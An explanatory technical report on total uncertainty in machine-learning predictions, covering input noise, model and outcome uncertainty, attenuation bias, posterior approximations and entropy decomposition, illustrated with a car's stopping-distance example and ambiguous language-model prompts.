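# Total uncertainty in machine learning systems with uncertain models and uncertain inputs

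## What is the total uncertainty of a learned system's output?

A learned system is a computer program that takes in a description of a situation and returns a prediction, using a rule derived from examples instead of written by a programmer. A designer chooses the general form of the rule but leaves certain numbers open, called the parameters and written θ. Training searches for values of θ that bring the rule's outputs close to the outcomes in a collection of past cases, the training data D. A trained model is the rule with those values filled in. θ may be a single slope, as in a straight-line rule, or billions of numbers, as in a neural network, which is a rule built from many layers of simple arithmetic units.

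The total uncertainty of a learned system's output is the spread of possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the input reading and the training data. The reading x may be a number from a sensor, the pixels of an image, or an answer on a form. The outcome depends on the true input x*, the state of the world that the reading records imperfectly. The training data D is a finite and often noisy sample of how outcomes depend on inputs. An output therefore rests on two inferences, from x to x* and from D to the model, and an error in either one carries through to the output. Most systems make both inferences implicitly, by using x as though it were x* and the trained parameters θ as though no other values could have fitted the data.

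### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car's system predicts stopping distance y, in metres, from measured speed x, using the learned rule y = θx. The speedometer shows 10 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s (the standard deviation measures how far a quantity typically lies from its mean). After training, θ has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An obstacle stands 25 metres ahead.

Multiplying the two best values gives 20 metres, so the car would stop with 5 metres to spare. But the true speed could easily be 11 and the right θ 2.3, which would give 25.3 metres. The designer needs to know the probability that y exceeds 25, and a single predicted distance doesn't provide it. She needs a whole distribution over y.

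### The predictive distribution

Statisticians call this the predictive distribution. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, give it in its usual form:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The vertical bar means "given". The formula averages the predictions that every possible setting of the parameters would give for this input, with more weight on settings that the training data make more plausible.

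Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024) found in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that most of the literature defines the total uncertainty of a prediction as outcome noise plus uncertainty about the model. This total treats the measured input as exact, so it omits a source of uncertainty when the input is noisy. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025), a paper on neural networks in astronomy, explains that averaging predictions over the model parameters θ does not correct this, because every prediction in the average still uses the observed input and any bias that enters with the input remains. The paper attributes the omission to machine learning's origins in areas such as computer vision, where input noise is negligible.

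The repair is older than deep learning, and statisticians know it as errors-in-variables. Cornford, Wright and colleagues (2000), in *Neural network modelling with input uncertainty*, treated the noise-free input as a hidden quantity and inferred it jointly with the network's parameters; their application was satellite radar used to predict winds over the sea. Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, worked the idea into current methods for large networks. With the true input in its place, the predictive distribution becomes a double integral:

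p(y | x, D) = ∫∫ p(y | x*, θ) p(x* | x) p(θ | D) dx* dθ

The first factor, p(y | x*, θ), is the distribution of the outcome when the true input and the right parameters are both known. For the car, it describes how stopping distances would vary at exactly the same speed. The second, p(x* | x), describes how plausible each true input is given the reading. It depends on how common each true input was to begin with as well as on the sensor's errors, so it is not the same as the sensor's error distribution. The third, p(θ | D), called the posterior, describes how plausible each parameter setting is after training. The two integrals add up the contributions of all combinations of true input and parameters.

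We can approximate the integral by repeated sampling. In each round, we draw a true speed from the second factor and a θ from the third, then use those two values to draw a stopping distance from the first factor. After many thousands of rounds, the histogram of distances approximates p(y | x, D). Martin and Elster obtain their predictions in essentially this way.

Writing the integrand as a plain product takes an assumption. The rules of probability alone yield only something longer:

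p(y | x*, θ, x, D) p(x* | θ, x, D) p(θ | x, D)

Getting from there to the short version requires removing terms in three places. In the first factor, x and D drop out if they add no information about the outcome once x* and θ are fixed. *Sources of Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) makes the corresponding assumption about a blurred image and the scene behind it. The assumption holds for brakes, which do not respond to the speedometer, but fails if a driver brakes harder because of what the display shows. In the third factor, x drops out if a new reading without its outcome gives no information about θ.

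The middle factor is where I would expect trouble, if this were an engineering review: — 

the same instrument often supplies both the training data and the new reading. Martin and Elster assume independence here explicitly, treating the new true input as unrelated to the ones behind the training data. Now let a speedometer that shows 5 percent too much record all the training speeds. The learned θ comes out about 5 percent too low, the next reading comes out 5 percent too high, and in the prediction the two errors cancel. A calculation that treats them as unrelated overstates the spread. Other shared causes can make errors reinforce each other, and then the same calculation understates it. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes the standard reference on such questions for measurement science, and JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns against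 leaving out dependencies of this kind without justification.

### Three sources, and where the boundary lies

Each factor contributes a source of uncertainty. Outcome noise, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is the variation in the outcome that would remain even if we knew the true input and the right model. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, is what remains unknown about the right input-output relation after training. Input uncertainty is what remains unknown about the true input after we take a reading. In the car example, gravel and tyre temperature would cause outcome noise, but we set this noise to zero for now, so only the speed and θ are uncertain.

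The same error can count as outcome noise, input uncertainty or model uncertainty, depending on how the system is modeled. Suppose three engineers work with the same speedometer. The first treats the displayed speed as the system's input. She trains on pairs of displayed speed and stopping distance, and finds that cars with the same displayed speed stop at different distances, partly because their true speeds differ. In her model, the speedometer's error is outcome noise. The second includes the speedometer in the system and models the true speed behind the display, so in his model the error is input uncertainty. The third notices that much of the error is a constant offset, adds the offset to θ and estimates it from data. What she doesn't know about the offset is model uncertainty.

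Published work is similarly divided over how to classify input noise. Gruber and colleagues split the variance of the outcome at a given noisy reading into the average noise at the true input and an extra term for not knowing that input, and count both as aleatoric. *Unified Uncertainties* (Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich, 2024) calls input noise aleatoric at the input, since more data will not remove it, but epistemic at the output, after it has passed through the model. Neither classification is the single right one, because the label depends on the modeller, as Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) argued for engineering reliability in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. In their account, an uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise.

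*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, notes that adding features to the input reduces supposedly irreducible outcome noise. Fakour and colleagues illustrate a drawback with two overlapping classes of points. A second feature separates the classes, which reduces outcome noise, but it also creates regions with no training data, which increases model uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues point out that some noise will remain under standard quantum mechanics, because no richer model will predict the moment of a radioactive decay.

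Relabelling the uncertainty does not change the total if the reading, the data and the assumptions stay the same. A second speed sensor would change the total because it adds information. The labels still matter in practice. The first engineer's model works only as long as the speedometers on the road err in the same way as those in her training data. If the car had a better speedometer, her noise term would be too wide, and she could not correct it because she never separated the instrument's share of the noise from the rest.

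### Putting a number on the spread

Variance and entropy are two common measures of spread. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, E[(y − E[y])²], where E is the average under the distribution. The standard deviation is its square root. The entropy is −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible outcomes, and is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The entropy of whether the car hits the obstacle is 1 bit if a hit and a miss are equally likely, and about 0.08 bits if the probability of a hit is 1 percent.

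*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the choice between variance and entropy follows from the decision at hand. It starts from a loss, a number for how bad each action is under each outcome, and defines uncertainty as the loss one expects from the action one believes is best. If the task is to name a single value and the loss is the squared error, the best choice is the mean and the expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state a probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happens, the best choice is to state what one believes, and the expected loss is the entropy. Neither loss is obviously the right one for a car 25 metres from an obstacle, since stopping in 24 metres is harmless but needing 26 means a collision. Two distributions of stopping distance with the same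 variance can give quite different probabilities of exceeding 25 metres.

Both measures describe the stated distribution but not whether it fits the world. Calibration describes that fit. A system is calibrated if events happen about as often as it predicts. For example, across many cases where it assigns an event a probability of 80 percent, the event happens in about 80 percent of them.

### How the total can escape

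The double integral defines the total exactly, but one obstacle to evaluating it is the amount of computation. In the car example, only the speed and the slope are unknown, so a laptop can handle every combination. For a neural network, the integral over θ has as many dimensions as there are parameters, and even the weight p(θ | D) is intractable in general, according to *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). Rudner and Toner (2024) conclude in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that practitioners must therefore approximate, and that they lose the guarantee attached to the exact calculation when they do. Noisy inputs increase the computation further. If an approximation needs M runs of the network for one input, and N samples are needed to cover the plausible true inputs, a single prediction takes N times M runs.

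Even if the computation succeeds, the result may be impossible to check. If the car stops after 22 metres, that single outcome fits a narrow distribution around 21 and a wide one around 20 about equally well. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues met this problem when they compared two ways of carrying input noise through a small network. No data set supplies the correct uncertainty for each case, so they raised the noise on the test inputs in steps, up to ten times its level in training, and watched whether the reported input uncertainty rose with it. It did with random sampling, but with a linear approximation it barely moved, and model uncertainty rose instead. They could tell that something was wrong because they controlled the noise, which nobody does with a real sensor in traffic.

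Stated probabilities can be checked against many outcomes, but only for conditions like those in which the outcomes arose. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned on the roads of San Francisco and then meets snow in Boston. Good calibration in San Francisco does not guarantee good calibration in Boston, and nobody can test calibration beforehand for conditions that nobody foresaw.

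Part of the uncertainty may also be missing from the model. At constant braking force, a car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so no value of θ makes y = θx correct, and the model is misspecified. More data make this harder to notice, because p(θ | D) concentrates on the best-fitting slope and model uncertainty shrinks towards zero, while the predictions for fast cars remain too short. The model also omits the state of the road. Gruber and colleagues show that omitting such a variable can make the stated noise too large in some conditions and too small in others. In this example, the stated noise would be too small on ice.

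*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term ontological uncertainty for doubt about whether the variables, the categories and the class of models are adequate. In Rudner and Toner's example, a program that reads handwritten zip codes must divide its probability among ten digits even when the image shows a squashed bug.

More computing power cannot account for a source of uncertainty that the model omits. An exact evaluation of the double integral for y = θx would be just as wrong on ice as a rough one. JCGM rightly asks that a measurement model include every source that contributes meaningfully, but no calculation inside the model can confirm that it does. Total uncertainty is therefore always relative to a list of sources. For the car, that list so far contains the speedometer's error and the spread of θ.

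## What can the system infer from an uncertain input?

A speedometer's data sheet describes how its readings scatter around a known true speed. To produce it, the manufacturer holds a test wheel at exactly 10 m/s, records many readings and reports their standard deviation. This is the distribution p(x | x*), the probability of a reading given the true input. A car on the road is in the opposite position. It has the reading and needs p(x* | x), the middle factor of the predictive distribution. Bayes' rule connects the two:

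p(x* | x) = p(x | x*) p(x*) / p(x)

The new term, p(x*), is the prior, which describes how common each true speed is before anyone looks at the speedometer. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

### From the reading to the true speed

The calculation is simplest when both the sensor's errors and the true speeds follow normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Let the errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let the true speeds on a given street have mean μ and standard deviation τ. Multiplying the two curves adds their exponents:

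−(x − x*)² / 2σ² − (x* − μ)² / 2τ²

The sum is quadratic in x*, so the product is again a bell curve. Collecting the terms in x*² gives its variance, and the terms in x* then give its mean:

variance = 1 / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

mean = μ + λ(x − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The car's speedometer has σ = 1 m/s. On a residential street where speeds average 8 m/s with τ = 2, λ is 0.8. When the display reads 10, the true speed averages 9.6 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.89. More cars on that street travel at 9 than at 11, so a display of 10 is more often too high than too low, and the estimate moves a fifth of the way towards the street's mean. On a faster road, where speeds average 13 m/s with the same spread, the same display gives an estimate of 10.6.

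This difference changes the probability that the car hits the obstacle 25 metres ahead. If θ is exactly 2, the car hits it when the true speed exceeds 12.5 m/s, which has a probability of about 0.06 percent on the street and 1.7 percent on the faster road. An engineer who centres the sensor's error on the displayed speed gets 0.6 percent in both places, which is ten times too high on the street and almost three times too low on the faster road.

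Her shortcut amounts to assuming that all true speeds are equally common. Martin and Elster explicitly make the same kind of assumption in their experiments by starting from a normal prior and letting its width grow without limit, which pushes λ to 1. This is reasonable when the sensor is precise compared with the spread of the inputs. With τ = 10 instead of 2, λ would be 0.99 and the correction would be very small. The shortcut is less accurate near a boundary. A car moving forwards cannot have a negative speed, so a display of 0.5 m/s implies a mean true speed of about 1.0 m/s, even if all positive speeds are equally common.

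Sometimes the true value varies around the recorded one. If a driver sets the cruise control to 10 m/s and the actual speed varies around that setting, the specification already describes x* given x, so the calculation needs no prior. Statisticians call this Berkson error, as opposed to classical error, where readings scatter around the truth. In course slides based on their textbook with Stefanski, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) give radiation dosimetry as an example of Berkson error and blood pressure as an example of classical error.

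### Finding the prior and the size of the error

The prior is hard to obtain because nobody observes the true inputs directly. Jiang and Ma (2024) show in *Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that we cannot compute p(y | x) without this distribution of true inputs, even if we know the sensor's error distribution and the relation between true input and outcome exactly. If all the distributions are normal, subtraction is enough. For example, if displayed speeds on the street have variance 5 and the sensor error has variance 1, the true speeds must have variance 4. For other distributions, we have to remove the effect of sensor error to recover an unknown curve, which is much harder.

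Jiang and Ma avoid this problem by positing a working prior that may be wrong. Their prediction intervals still reach the stated coverage as the data grow, and a correct prior only makes the intervals more stable. But the coverage is guaranteed only on average over all readings, so the intervals could still be too short for cars displaying 12 m/s and too long for cars displaying 8 m/s.

The sensor's σ is easier to find. *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* (2026) points out that some medical devices come with a known error variance. <br>

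The same paper describes the usual Bayesian approach, which treats the unknown true values as extra parameters to estimate. When no specification gives the size of the measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert recommend comparing some readings with exact measurements, repeating the measurement, or using the figure from a similar study. The difference between two readings of the same speed has variance 2σ², so half the average squared difference estimates σ².

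Repeated measurements can also test the assumption of normality. In a nutrition study that Carroll and Ruppert describe, each woman recalled her diet six times. The recorded calories were far from normally distributed, but the differences between a woman's own recalls were roughly normal. This suggests that the errors were normal but the true intakes were not, in which case the formulas above would give the wrong correction.

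Repeating a measurement cannot reveal an offset that all the readings share. The same problem arises when the input is another model's output. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) splits the error of such an input into measurement noise and the error of the model that produced it, and running the same model again reveals only the noise.

### What noisy inputs do to a fitted slope

Training data usually contain readings too, and their noise changes what the model learns. Suppose the true stopping distance is exactly 2x*, and a designer fits a line with an intercept, y = a + bx, to displayed speeds and stopping distances from the residential street. Least squares, the standard method, sets the slope to the covariance of x and y (a measure of how they vary together) divided by the variance of x. The speedometer's error is unrelated to the stopping distance, so it leaves the covariance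 at 2τ². But it adds σ² to the variance of x. With plenty of data, the slope therefore approaches

b = 2τ² / (τ² + σ²) = 2λ

Statisticians call this flattening "attenuation" and λ the "attenuation factor". In the street example, the fitted slope is 1.6 instead of 2, and the intercept is 3.2 metres. A line forced through zero, like the earlier rule y = θx, flattens far less because its slope depends mostly on the average speed and only a little on the spread.

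More data do not help, since λ does not depend on the sample size. A more flexible model does not help either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* reports an experiment with a neural network of over 4,000 parameters, trained on 1,000 noisy examples of the rule y = 2x. The predictions kept about 90 percent of their proper range when the noise was a third as large as the spread of the inputs, half when the two were equal, and a tenth when the noise was about three times as large. Fitting a straight line gave the same results. Penalising large parameters, a common remedy for overfitting, made no difference.

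Whether this is a bias, as the paper calls it, depends on the question. Cars truly travelling at 12 m/s need 24 metres to stop, but the street's line predicts 22.4 metres on average. Cars *displaying* 12 m/s stop in 22.4 metres on average, exactly as predicted. The λ in the slope is the same λ that pulled the inferred speed back towards the street's mean, so training on noisy readings has built the prior into the line. No line predicts stopping distance better from the displayed speed, but this one is wrong for learning how distance depends on true speed, and on average it underestimates the stopping distances of the fastest cars.

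Noise in one input also distorts the coefficients of the others. Suppose the designer adds the gear as an input, which the car reports without error and which has no effect on stopping distance. Speed rises by 3 m/s per gear on average, with a variance of 1 around that average. Once the gear is known, the remaining variation in speed is smaller but the sensor's error is unchanged, so the attenuation factor falls to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. By Carroll and Ruppert's formulas, the coefficient on speed drops to 1, and the model adds 3 metres of stopping distance per gear. The predictions stay good while drivers change gear as they did in the training data, but for a driver who holds a low gear at high speed, the predicted distance is much too short. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) notes that all the slopes will typically be biased unless the noisy input is uncorrelated with the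 rest. With many noisy inputs, according to *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026), the pattern of bias becomes difficult even to describe.

### Counting the same noise twice

Carroll and Ruppert show that input noise also increases the variance of the scatter around the line, from the variance of the outcome noise alone to that variance plus (1 − λ)θ²τ². In the example, the outcome noise is zero and the second term is 3.2, so the scatter has a standard deviation of 1.8 metres. A designer who looks only at the fit would mistake this scatter for outcome noise, although all of it comes from the speedometer.

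Suppose a safety engineer remembers that the speedometer is imprecise and adds its error to the prediction. She multiplies σ² = 1 by the square of the fitted slope, which gives 2.56, and adds this to the prediction's variance for a total of 5.76. For a display of 10 m/s, she gets a 0.8 percent probability of needing more than 25 metres, thirteen times the correct value, because she has counted the noise twice. The mistake is cautious, but it could make a car brake hard for no reason.

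McHutchon and Rasmussen, in *Gaussian Process Training with Input Noise*, measured how much input noise inflates an ordinary model's estimate of output noise. They used Gaussian processes, which are models that assign probabilities to whole curves. They generated 60 points from a near-square wave, with input noise of 0.3 and output noise of 0.05. A standard Gaussian process, which treats inputs as exact, estimated the output noise at 0.16. Their modified version estimated 0.052 for the output and 0.305 for the input.

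The modified version can separate the two because input noise matters most where the curve is steep. Input noise adds roughly the input variance times the squared slope to the variance of the outcome, so scatter that grows with the slope suggests that the inputs are noisy. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so its scatter doesn't show this pattern. Jiang and Ma note that for a straight line with normal errors and normal true inputs, the data cannot determine both noise levels without repeated readings or other outside information.

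Martin and Elster found the same trade-off in neural networks, where the estimated output noise fell as they raised the assumed input noise. They had to fix the ratio between the two, because training otherwise often drove the input noise to zero. Their method made little difference to the accuracy of the predictions but improved coverage. At the highest noise level on a one-dimensional test problem, its 95 percent intervals covered the true curve 91 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for an ordinary network. On a five-dimensional problem, the figures were 79 and 42 percent. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the ordinary network's intervals included only model uncertainty and left out its estimated output noise, which had absorbed the input noise.

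### When can a system ignore input noise?

A system can treat its readings as exact if it learned from readings with the same noise, taken from the same population. The table gives the stopping distance and its standard deviation when the display shows 10 m/s, for three combinations of speedometers on the residential street. The calibration slope is the slope of the line that relates actual outcomes to predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

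| Speeds in training | Speeds in use | Predicted distance (m) | Correct distance (m) | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact | noisy | 20 ± 0 | 19.2 ± 1.8 | 0.8 |
| noisy | noisy | 19.2 ± 1.8 | 19.2 ± 1.8 | 1 |
| noisy | exact | 19.2 ± 1.8 | 20 ± 0 | 1.25 |

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, found the same ordering in simulations of medical models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a condition. Such mismatches are common in medicine. Researchers often average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic may take only one. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* also lists differences in measurement error as a cause of poor performance, even when the patients are alike.

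The last row shows that a better sensor can make a system's predictions worse. If a mechanic installs a perfect speedometer and nobody retrains the model, the model still predicts 25.6 metres when the display reads 14 m/s, but the car now needs 28. Gruber and colleagues regard training on noisy inputs and then using exact ones as the main case in which a predictive model needs correction. They add that the correction introduces its own uncertainties, and that hardly anyone has studied how much correction is best for prediction.

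The best prediction depends on the population of true inputs as well as the sensor's noise. For a display of 10, the street's line predicts 19.2 metres, but the average on the faster road is 21.2 metres. The brakes and the speedometer are the same in both places, and only the prior has changed. A system that keeps the prior, the sensor's error and the physical relation as separate parts can replace the prior without changing the others, while one that learned a direct rule from display to distance needs new training data. Keeping the parts separate can help even when the prior stays the same. In Jiang and Ma's numerical experiments, predictions that used the known relation between true input and outcome were substantially better than those from modelling the outcome directly from the readings.

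### Denoising Neural Processes

*DnNP* (2026) extends neural processes, which are networks trained on many small, related tasks, to infer true inputs from readings. In each task, the network receives some points with known outcomes, condenses them into a hidden variable z that describes the function behind the task, and predicts the outcomes at other points. Standard neural processes treat all inputs as exact. A Denoising Neural Process adds a small network, the denoiser, that turns each reading into a distribution over true inputs. To make a prediction, the program draws true inputs from the denoiser, then a z that fits them and the known outcomes, and computes the new outcome from both. Training favours true inputs that predict the outcomes well and could plausibly have produced the readings, and it penalises the denoiser for distributions far from the prior.

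The paper proves that a predictor which treats readings as exact, and whose stated variance is fixed at the outcome noise σ_y², keeps an error that no choice of mean can remove. Let v be the variance that the outcome really has given the reading, which is σ_y² plus whatever the input uncertainty adds. The predictor's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution (the average log-probability it loses by stating the wrong one) is at least

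½ (v/σ_y² − 1 − log(v/σ_y²))

The bound is zero if the input uncertainty adds no variance, 0.002 if it adds 10 percent, and about 0.15 if it doubles the variance. For small noise, the bound shrinks with the fourth power of the input's standard deviation, so halving that standard deviation reduces the bound to a sixteenth.

This result depends on the fixed variance. If a predictor learned its variance from noisy training data, that variance would include the input noise, as it did for the standard Gaussian process. In the example of the residential street, the predictor would then match the correct distribution exactly. If the slope varied, the variance it predicts would also have to vary with the input. A companion theorem shows that a Denoising Neural Process can remove the error entirely if the denoiser equals the true p(x* | x) and the network equals the true function, but training may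 not achieve either.

The paper's main practical test used 34 air-quality sensors in Brookline, Massachusetts, from May to September 2024. The task was to predict fine-particle pollution at sensors held out of training, using the values at other sensors and location, temperature and humidity. The input noise came from the manufacturer's specifications, ±0.2 °C for temperature and ±1.8 percent for humidity. With location and humidity as inputs, the paper's model had a root-mean-square error 30 percent lower than that of a standard neural process, 0.320 compared with 0.457 on a logarithmic scale. Its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the observed values, was 73 percent lower, 0.296 compared with 1.098. These were the largest gains among three sets of inputs. With both temperature and humidity, the reductions were 19 and 62 percent.

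The 73 percent is hard to interpret because this score's zero point depends on the units of the outcome. The difference of 0.8 is more informative. It means that the new model assigned the actual outcomes about 2.2 times as much probability density, on a geometric average.

The size of the gains is also puzzling. An error of 0.2 °C is tiny compared with the range of temperatures over a summer, and by the paper's fourth-power rule, noise that small should barely affect a standard model unless pollution depends very steeply on temperature. Perhaps the random draws from the denoiser keep the network from overfitting, which would help even with perfect sensors. Training a standard neural process with the same random disturbance of its inputs would test this, but the paper does not report that comparison.

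In a second test, on air pressure at 29 Californian weather stations, the error fell for all three sets of inputs, while the negative log-likelihood improved for two and tied for the third. In simulations, the method still worked when the assumed noise level was between half and twice the true level. However, it assumes that errors are independent across observations, so it would miss a bias that neighbouring sensors share. According to the paper, such biases occur in both applications.

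### Ambiguous sentences as uncertain inputs

A language model's input can be uncertain even if every character arrives intact. Suppose someone in Boston asks, "Is it the same time in Portland?" The answer is yes for Portland, Maine, and no for Portland, Oregon. Here x is the sentence and x* is the question the person meant. This ambiguity arises when the person puts the question into words. Gruber and colleagues mention a different input error for text, which arises later, when a program converts the words into numbers.

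The predictive distribution keeps its form, with a sum over interpretations in place of the integral over speeds:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x*) p(x* | x)

In 2023, Hou and colleagues proposed input clarification ensembling, a method for estimating the parts of total uncertainty. A language model writes several clarified versions of the prompt and answers each one, and the method compares the answers. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 95 percent when the prompt specifies Maine and 5 percent when it specifies Oregon. With equal weights, the average probability is 50 percent, which gives a total entropy of 1 bit. The entropy within each clarification is only 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits come from disagreement between the interpretations.

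A model might also answer "yes" half the time to an obscure question with a single meaning. The total uncertainty is again 1 bit, but clarifying the question removes none of it. Repeated answers to the original prompts would look the same in both cases, even though only the first person needs a follow-up question. Hou and colleagues classify the disagreement as aleatoric and the rest as epistemic. In this report's terms, the disagreement is input uncertainty, and the rest can include both model uncertainty and outcome noise.

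The result depends on which clarifications the model writes. If three of four clarifications concern Maine, the disagreement falls from 0.71 to 0.56 bits, although the original sentence has not changed. An interpretation that the model never produces gets no weight. The model's choice of clarifications therefore acts as a prior over interpretations, and usually nobody has checked it against what people mean.

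Does a probability over interpretations then mean the same as one over sensor errors? For the Portland question, I think it can. 

If we asked a thousand people who typed that sentence in Boston which city they meant, and 700 said the one in Maine, that 70 percent would be a frequency, like the share of cars displaying 10 m/s that are actually going faster than 11 m/s. The frequency would be different in Seattle, just as the speedometer's probabilities changed from one road to another.

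The comparison is weaker when the possible meanings are hard to list. Speeds lie on a known scale, and a small error in speed usually causes a small error in the stopping distance, but interpretations have no such scale. Averaging the flight times to the two Portlands gives a number that is wrong for both, so it is better for the system to ask which city the person means, much as a car might use a second sensor.

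A system can't infer the true input when there isn't one. Someone who asks for "a cheap hotel" may have no price limit in mind until they see the options. A model can still assign a 70 percent probability to "under 100 dollars", and that estimate may help it choose which hotels to show first. But the person has no intended limit at that moment to check the estimate against, and a follow-up question about price may lead them to form one.

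## What does training leave unknown about the model?

Suppose a designer has only two training cases and has measured both exactly. One car stopped in 16 metres from 8 m/s, and another in 20 metres from 10 m/s. The rule y = 2x fits both cases, but so does every rule of the form

y = 2x + c(x − 8)(x − 10)

because the added term is zero at the two training speeds. If c is 0.1, the predicted distance at 9 m/s is 17.9 metres instead of 18, which hardly matters. At 20 m/s it is 52 metres instead of 40. Every value of c fits the data equally well, so the data leave the prediction at 20 m/s open.

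Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step, and different starting points usually lead to different final values of θ. Some of these values compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes θ but none of the predictions. Other values give the same predictions on the training inputs but different predictions elsewhere, and model uncertainty should reflect those differences.

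When outcomes are noisy, even a rule with one parameter stays uncertain. Take y = θx, with outcome noise of standard deviation σ and all slopes equally plausible beforehand. Bayes' rule then gives θ a normal posterior with variance

σ² / Σx²

where the sum runs over the training speeds. With 3 metres of noise, a single test stop from 10 m/s gives θ a standard deviation of 0.3, the figure in the original car example. Nine such stops reduce it to 0.1.

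### Approximating the posterior

A neural network's posterior has no exact formula, so practitioners collect several plausible parameter settings, run the network with each one and compare the predictions. The common methods differ in how they find the settings.

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior distribution over every parameter, usually a bell curve centred on zero. In variational inference, the designer picks a family of simple distributions, often a separate bell curve for each parameter, and training adjusts their centres and widths to match the posterior as closely as possible. Separate curves cannot represent parameters that have to change together. For each prediction, the program draws several sets of parameter values from the fitted curves and runs the network with each set.

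The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves at the best-fitting setting, and replaces the posterior with a bell curve whose logarithm has the same curvature there. For y = θx, the second derivative is −Σx²/σ² everywhere, so the method recovers the variance above exactly. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of second derivatives has a trillion entries, so practitioners often apply the method to the last layer alone. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, point out that variational inference and the Laplace approximation often capture only one of the posterior's many peaks.

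During training, dropout switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. All units are normally on once the network is in use, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching some off at random, so 50 runs on the same input give 50 different predictions. Kuhn and Heusinger-Heß (2026), in *Gaussian Neural Networks*, describe this as a way to approximate a Bayesian network without adding parameters. The designer chooses what share of the units to switch off, which affects how much the predictions vary.

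A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. The networks can end up at different peaks of the posterior, and the program treats them as draws from it. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ensembles have only five to ten members because training takes so much computation.

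### Splitting the entropy

All these methods produce a set of predictions for one input. If the predictions are probabilities, the standard summary splits the total entropy as in the example of the two Portlands, with these predictions in place of the answers to clarified prompts:

H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + mutual information

The average entropy represents outcome noise, because it would remain even if we knew which prediction was correct. The mutual information represents model uncertainty. It is the average number of bits we would learn about the outcome by finding out which prediction was correct.

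The table shows the split, in bits, for several beliefs about the probability that the car hits the obstacle.

| Predictions | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| both members 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| one member 0%, the other 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| one member 40%, the other 60% | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| one member 80%, the other 100% | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

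In the top two rows, the average prediction is 50 percent and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, but the right response may differ between them. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) give the example of an image classifier. A person may be able to name an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the classifier, but if something hides the object, the system needs a new picture. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant when a decision cannot wait for a person's answer or a new picture.

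Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance. A system with no information about a probability might treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. The split then attributes 0.72 bits to outcome noise, although the system has no evidence of noise. It attributes the full bit to model uncertainty only when the members predict 0 and 100 percent, but ruling out every value in between already requires a lot of information.

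They also object that the measure changes when a belief shifts without getting wider. The members are 20 points apart in both of the last two rows, but the mutual information is almost four times as large near certainty. That is reasonable if the task calls for the logarithmic loss, which penalizes errors near certainty more heavily, but it makes mutual information harder to accept as a measure of how much the system still has to learn.

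Their last objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of model uncertainty and outcome noise. Before any training, total uncertainty and model uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If those maximums are equal, the outcome noise term must be zero, even when outcomes are noisy.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* traces the problem to what the terms estimate. It defines reducible uncertainty as the uncertainty that unlimited further data would remove, so the only sure way to find it is to collect the data. The model's split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is a forecast of the result. For example, if a coin always lands heads but the model initially treats every bias as equally plausible, its forecast before the first toss is that 0.72 bits of entropy will remain after unlimited tosses. In fact, enough tosses would bring the entropy to zero. In the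 paper's simulations, which used models simple enough for exact inference, the forecasts could be far off after a few observations and improved as the number grew to 1,000. Mutual information still works well for choosing which example to label next. The paper suggests that this is because it predicts the immediate gain in knowledge about the parameters better than it predicts the long-run improvement in predictions.

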